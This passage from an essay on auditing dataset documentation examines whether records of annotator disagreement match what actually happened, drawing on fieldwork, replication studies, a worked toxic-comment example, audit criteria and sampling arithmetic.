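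Kunilovskaya and colleagues argue that low agreement comes partly from vague writing in the papers, but the code "None" shows that at least one of their own categories is poorly defined.

The alpha of 0.585 probably also overstates the method's reliability, because it comes from the papers that were easier to code. The researchers started with 61 papers and excluded 20, either because coders could not agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because the paper had too many complicated tasks.

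Errors of this size can substantially change individual figures. Gemini's answer on released guidelines differed from the settled answer 28% of the time. If the full audit had the same error rate and every error was in the same direction, the true share of tasks with released guidelines could be as low as 6% or as high as 62%, rather than the estimated 34.1%. Errors in opposite directions will partly cancel out, so the true share is probably much closer to the estimate. Large contrasts, such as the one between recruitment and training, are more reliable than exact percentages. Scores for single papers are the least reliable, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues advise against using them to criticise individual authors.

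Adding a second AI model doesn't solve the problem. In the review of teaching evaluations, two models agreed about 90% of the time on whether a study contained a given piece of information, but Eicher and da Silva point out that this measures consistency, not accuracy. A third model settled the disputes. It had to support each positive answer with a passage copied from the study, and the researchers rejected 347 answers that lacked one. This rule catches invented facts but doesn't show when the model has overlooked information in the study.

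Two researchers on that project also disagreed when they separately judged whether the same 51 records belonged in the review. They agreed on 36, with a kappa of only 0.11. They disagreed about which studies to include, not what the studies reported, but that choice can change every percentage calculated afterwards.

Even perfectly reliable coders could only establish what a document contains. If the team in the example wrote "majority vote" but a manager had changed two of the labels afterwards, the team would still receive full credit for reporting its method. Another team might have carefully discussed every disputed comment but lost the point because its paper didn't mention the discussions.

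## Testing whether the record matches what happened

A complete record can still be inaccurate, because people may not have done what it reports. Testing its accuracy requires comparing it with other evidence, such as the annotators' individual answers, the project's files or participants' memories. Researchers who have examined such evidence have found many mismatches, though little of what they describe looks like deliberate deception.

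### Choices that nobody writes down

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 346 papers in which annotation was a substantial part of the work, found by screening 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. One of its themes is that annotators constantly make small decisions that projects don't record, such as how to crop an image or what to do with an item that almost fits a label. A developer can therefore describe the official procedure accurately and still give a wrong idea of how the labels came about.

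The review also describes workers who set aside their own judgement and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid. Individual annotators' labels are usually the best evidence of disagreement, but in these cases they record guesses about the requester.

Munir and colleagues grouped 346 papers by theme but did not count how many projects had left choices unrecorded, so their review gives little indication of how common the problem is. They also argue openly for preserving disagreement. Several of their claims rest on the fieldwork and interviews described below, so the review and those studies are not independent evidence.

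*A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises research by Wang and two colleagues, who surveyed 44 practitioners and interviewed 16 about how they think about the diversity of their annotators. Under tight deadlines, practitioners resolved inconsistent labels themselves. Most relied on outside platforms for annotation, and many knew little about the annotators, partly because of privacy and legal limits. The person who fills in a datasheet may therefore have to guess who the annotators were, and may also have changed their labels. The evidence is self-reported, but practitioners had little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on them.

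### Labels that clients decide

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question went to a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client, who made the final decision. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong.

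At both companies, staff settled doubts more often by asking a superior than by discussing them with each other. Miceli and colleagues found that nobody recorded who had taken part in these decisions or what criteria they had used. Suppose the client in the toxic-comment example had told D and E to change their answers to "not toxic". The saved file would show five people in agreement, and a datasheet that reported a unanimous vote would match the file but misdescribe what happened.

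A client is entitled to set a standard, as in any prescriptive task, but the record is misleading if it presents the client's decision as agreement among annotators.

In another project, a potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count vehicles at a petrol station and devise its own categories. The quality analyst said the team still tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, the company considered having only one annotator count each category, which would have left no disagreement to report. The analyst worried about how to check the annotators' accuracy and said the client would not pay for cross-checking.

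For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) collected 210 instruction documents from three online platforms and an outsourcing company, and conducted 55 interviews with workers in Venezuela and Argentina, managers, and practitioners who outsource such work. The instructions encouraged workers to think about what the client wanted, and some threatened bans or non-payment. Workers who struggled with the language used Google Translate or wrote their own guides in Spanish. The official guidelines that a developer publishes may therefore differ from the text that some annotators read.

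These studies are better evidence of how mismatches arise than of how often they occur. Miceli and colleagues chose their two companies partly because such companies were the most willing to give researchers access, and the founder of the Sofia company suggested the workers they interviewed there. However, managers at larger annotation companies confirmed that there are usually several layers of staff between the annotator and the final label.

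### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Another way to test a record is to try to repeat the work using it. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) wanted to repeat published experiments in which people judged the output of language systems. They found 177 candidate papers and excluded 61, some because repeating the experiment would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators or required specialists such as doctors.

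Of the remaining 116 papers, fewer than 5% contained enough public information for anyone to repeat the experiment. The number of evaluators was unclear in 59 papers and the type of evaluator in 37. Belz and colleagues wrote to every paper's authors and received replies for 45 papers. They obtained full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. When authors replied but couldn't help, the usual reason was that they had since left their post, often a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files.

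Missing information makes a record incomplete, not false. The evidence about faithfulness comes from the six experiments that Belz and colleagues selected to repeat, for which they could compare the papers with the underlying details. Five of the six had problems. Among the problems they list are:

- errors in the published results, which made some systems look better or worse than they were
- a reported number of items that did not match the files
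- evaluators who had supposedly done equal amounts of work but had done very different amounts
- items that the researchers meant to put in random order but didn't
- the use of one preferred participant's judgements instead of some form of average

Six experiments are too few to estimate an error rate, and Belz and colleagues chose them to cover a range of designs. The researchers who ran them had answered several rounds of questions, so they may have kept better files than most. Belz and colleagues withheld the names of the flawed papers to protect reputations, so readers can't check their findings.

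Reiter (2024), in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, adds that some of the papers the project later repeated used methods that are hard to replicate and that he suspects do not give meaningful results. Evaluations can be repeated when the original researchers cooperate. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeated human evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors, and acknowledges help from Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich.

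Repeating an experiment tests the record only indirectly, because new evaluators may judge differently from the first group even if the original paper was completely accurate. Comparing the paper with the original files is a more direct test and usually costs less.

### Six criteria and how to game them

The table lists six criteria for a faithful record of disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher propose one, and another is based on a practice proposed by Munir and colleagues. The other four criteria and all the tests are inferences from the problems described above.

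| Criterion | Test | How a developer could game it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released labels follow the stated rule | Apply the rule to the annotator-level labels and compare the results | State a rule that fits any result, such as "majority vote with expert review", or edit the individual answers | Inferred from the errors in published results that Belz and colleagues found |
| The reported number of disputes matches the logs | Count the split votes and escalations in the log | Settle disputes by telephone, or define "dispute" narrowly | Inferred from the mismatched item counts and workloads in the same experiments |
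| People wrote down reasons at the time | Compare the date of each reason with the dates of the decision and the release | Write reasons promptly but make them all "per guidelines" | Munir and colleagues want logs of discretionary choices and the reasons for them; the date test is inferred |
| Annotators and dissenters recognise the account | Show it privately to a random sample of them and ask what is wrong or missing | Let managers choose whom to ask, or make future work depend on the answers | Inferred from the fieldwork |
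| Choices at different stages fit together | Check whether recruitment, instructions, aggregation and public claims support each other | Write a consistent story afterwards | Fazelpour and Fleisher |
| The record shows what each objection changed | Trace each objection to a new label, a new guideline or a reason for changing nothing | Credit an objection with a change the developer had already planned | Inferred; Miceli and colleagues ask only that documents state who resolved discrepancies |

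A developer's documents can all be accurate even when the choices they record don't fit together. Suppose a developer recruits ten people who have experienced online harassment because they recognise threats that others miss, then adds 40 people without that experience and takes a majority vote. In the model card, the developer describes the classifier as informed by people who have faced harassment. The recruitment record, the description of the voting rule and the model card may each be accurate, but the 40 can outvote the ten every time. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue more generally that recruiting people with relevant knowledge brings little benefit if the task doesn't let that knowledge affect the outcome.

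An annotator who labelled thousands of comments won't remember most of them, so an auditor will learn more by asking how the team handled disputes than by asking about a single label. A dissenter may reject an accurate account of a dispute because she still thinks the decision was wrong. The auditor should ask her whether the account describes her objection correctly, not whether she accepts the outcome.

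A developer can cheat on any one of these tests, but cheating on several at once is harder. For example, a developer that falsely claims to have used majority vote could pass the first test by changing annotator A's saved answer from "not toxic" to "toxic". But the new answer would conflict with a log whose last hash an outsider holds, and perhaps with what A remembers.

### A check on the ten comments

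Suppose a developer publishes the ten comments with every annotator's answer. In the datasheet, the developer gives the rule for the final labels as "majority vote". Anyone can apply that rule and compare the results with the released labels:

| Comment | Votes for "toxic" | Label by majority vote | Released label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 of 5 | Toxic | Toxic |
| 5 to 7 | 0 of 5 | Not toxic | Not toxic |
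| 8 | 2 of 5 (D and E) | Not toxic | **Toxic** |
| 9 | 2 of 5 (D and E) | Not toxic | **Toxic** |
| 10 | 2 of 5 (D and E) | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Eight of the ten labels match, but seven of those belong to unanimous comments, which would match under almost any rule. Only the three split comments test the claim, and two of their labels don't match. Somebody either overrode the vote twice or made two mistakes, and the datasheet doesn't explain the discrepancies. The two mismatches raise the share of comments labelled toxic from 40% to 60%. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.64 because it is calculated from the individual answers, not the released labels, so a reader who checked only the agreement score would find nothing wrong.

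No rule based only on the votes can explain the released labels, because the same people voted the same way on all three comments. Labelling a comment toxic when at least two annotators do, for example, would make comment 10 toxic too. Whoever changed the labels must have used other information, perhaps the text of the comments, or made an error.

The answer would be less clear if the dissenting pair had varied. Suppose A and B had called comment 8 toxic, C and D comment 9, and A and E comment 10, and the developer had released comments 8 and 10 as toxic. A's answers alone would then reproduce all ten labels. An auditor might suspect that the developer relied on a preferred annotator, which is one of the problems Belz and colleagues found. With only three split comments, though, the match could easily be a coincidence, because there are just three ways to choose two of them and one matches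 A's votes. The same pattern across 300 split comments would be much harder to explain by chance.

The next step is to ask for the log. An adjudicator may have ruled that comment 8 was toxic because local sources confirmed that it contained an insult. That override would probably improve the label, and the developer would only need to correct the datasheet to "majority vote, with adjudication of escalated comments". If the log contains no ruling on comment 9, the override of that comment's label remains unexplained even after the correction. An auditor should report the two overrides separately, since the first points to careless documentation and the second to a decision nobody can account for.

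### How many labels to sample

Software can recompute every label in a dataset within seconds if the individual answers are available. Sampling matters when a person has to do the checking, for instance by opening each comment's log, reading the reasons and contacting the annotators.

If a share *p* of the labels were overridden and an auditor draws *n* labels at random from a large dataset, the probability that the sample contains at least one override is:

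1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If overrides affect 5% of labels, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of containing at least one. The auditor would need 299 labels for the same chance at a 1% rate, and about 3,000 at a 0.1% rate. As a rule of thumb, the required sample size is 3 divided by the rate.

A sample of 59 labels with no overrides is fairly strong evidence that the override rate is below 5%, but a developer with 100,000 labels could still have overridden thousands of them. The sample is also too small to estimate the rate well, because at a true rate of 5% it would contain only about three overrides on average.

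The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every override in the sample. If the auditor could not recognise half of them, the chance of finding one at a 5% rate would drop from 95% to 78%, and the auditor would need 119 labels to bring it back to 95%. The auditor must also choose the sample after the developer has fixed the dataset and the log, because a developer who chose the 59 labels could pick only labels that would pass the check.

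If vote counts are available, auditors can save work by sampling only split items. Suppose annotators disagreed on 30% of the items in a dataset, and the 5% of items that were overridden were all among them. One in six split items would then have an override, and a sample of 17 would be enough. This shortcut misses overrides of unanimous votes. These should be rare, but they most need an explanation, so it is worth adding a few unanimous items to the sample.

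### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can recompute labels if a developer releases the individual answers or just the vote counts. They can compare versions of a dataset and look for labels that changed without a note. They can also check whether a paper, a datasheet and a model card give the same numbers of annotators and items.

Readers can sometimes find contradictions in published figures even when the developer releases no individual answers. Suppose a datasheet reports that five annotators each gave the same ten comments one of two labels, that they were unanimous on 90% of the comments, and that average agreement between pairs of annotators was 82%. Those figures can't all be right, because only one comment was split, and even the worst possible split, three to two, leaves four of the ten pairs in agreement. The average must be at least (9 × 1 + 0.4) / 10, or 94%. A reader can't tell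 which figure is wrong but can ask the developer.

Researchers can sometimes reach annotators without going through the developer. Miceli and Posada interviewed platform workers in Venezuela by video call, and such interviews can show whether annotators worked from the official guidelines. But workers may have signed confidentiality agreements, and they often don't know which company or product their labels are for, so researchers may be unable to connect what they say to a particular dataset.

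The remaining tests require access to logs, internal messages and staff. Even researchers who gain access to a company may be unable to publish what they learn. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and one client asked them not to reveal the exact labels in a project on damaged cars.

### Who could do the rest

Fazelpour and Fleisher want frameworks for auditing AI and managing its risks to include systematic checks of how developers handle disagreement. They point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework overlooks the issue, even though it emphasises process. They do not say who should carry out the checks.

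Requests to authors are unlikely to be enough, given that Belz and colleagues heard back about only 39% of the papers they asked about. A conference could require authors, when they submit a paper, to deposit the individual answers and a script that turns them into the final labels, before anyone changes jobs or deletes files. Reviewers would then only need to run the script to check the labels.

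For commercial datasets, an outside auditor could read confidential logs and publish only the results, much as METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from its public risk report. Regulators could do the same when they already have a reason to examine the data. The FDA's draft guidance asks medical device companies how they settled disagreements between clinicians, so FDA reviewers could request the clinicians' original answers and recompute a sample of the results.

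Miceli and colleagues report that important clients often hire consultants to evaluate annotation companies. These consultants may be good at finding careless annotators, but because the client pays them, they have little incentive to report that the client overruled careful ones.

Belz and colleagues suggest a simpler check that needs no regulator, in which someone outside the project could try to fill in a detailed datasheet from the paper and note where they get stuck. They found that authors often believed they had answered every question in such a datasheet when their answers could still be misinterpreted. The check mainly finds gaps and ambiguities, but a description that two people interpret differently can't be checked until somebody clarifies it.

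### When a check isn't worth its cost

For much low-risk data, a full check could cost more than it is worth. Suppose a hobbyist pays annotators $0.10 per answer to sort 1,000 holiday photographs, with five answers per photograph, for a total of $500. If an auditor charges $50 an hour and needs ten minutes to trace each label, checking a sample of 59 costs about $490 and nearly doubles the budget. The auditor would probably find only that somebody had changed a few labels from "beach" to "harbour" without recording why.

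Checking is expensive for researchers too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that the human coding they used to check Gemini's work took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per annotation task. The coders only had to agree on what the papers contained and did not examine any logs.

This objection is convincing for interviews and log audits, but much less so for recomputing labels, which takes a few lines of code once the individual answers exist. The risk also depends on how the dataset is used. Another developer could use the hobbyist's photographs to test software that guides blind pedestrians along a waterfront, where confusing a beach with a harbour matters. Keeping the individual answers and a short list of overrides takes little effort and lets later users decide whether a full audit is worthwhile.

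Nobody seems to have compared the cost of such checks with what they reveal. Belz and colleagues' experience suggests that checking the files closely is often productive, but they examined experiments whose results other researchers might rely on, not routine labels.

### Disagreement that nobody voiced

These tests all compare a record with a trace of what happened, such as a vote, a log entry or a memory of an objection. An annotator who hides a disagreement leaves no such trace. Suppose E privately thinks comment 8 is toxic but marks it "not toxic" because the company has refused to pay for answers that the client disliked. The saved vote is now four to one. Recomputing the majority label gives the recorded result, the dispute count matches the log, and there is no objection to trace. E might tell an interviewer what happened, but the fear of losing pay could also keep E quiet in the interview.

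Social pressure can have the same effect without any threat. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which people suppressed dissenting views to show they belonged or to avoid disapproval, even when the consensus was an illusion. Groups whose members have similar backgrounds are especially prone to this, because people assume the others agree with them and don't ask.

One of the projects in Sofia shows how hard it is to interpret annotators' silence. A client sent a short email asking annotators to label the faces in personal photographs by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities. The researchers pressed the annotators on how they could tell, for instance, whether someone was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, insisted that everything was clear and said, "I think this is a project nobody asked me about." The annotators may have found the labels obvious, but an intern assessing the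 company's social impact offered other explanations, including a lack of curiosity among the workers and the difficulty of discussing race and gender across a language barrier. An accurate record of the project would contain no disputes under any of these explanations.

Developers need new evidence to distinguish honest answers from those given to please the client. A developer could randomly assign some annotators to a group that receives full pay whatever they answer, and tell them so in advance. If that group marked 40% of comments as toxic and annotators under the usual rules marked 30%, pressure to please the client would be a likely cause of the gap. The developer could then estimate how much the usual rules shift answers overall, but could not identify which annotators had held back or on which comments.
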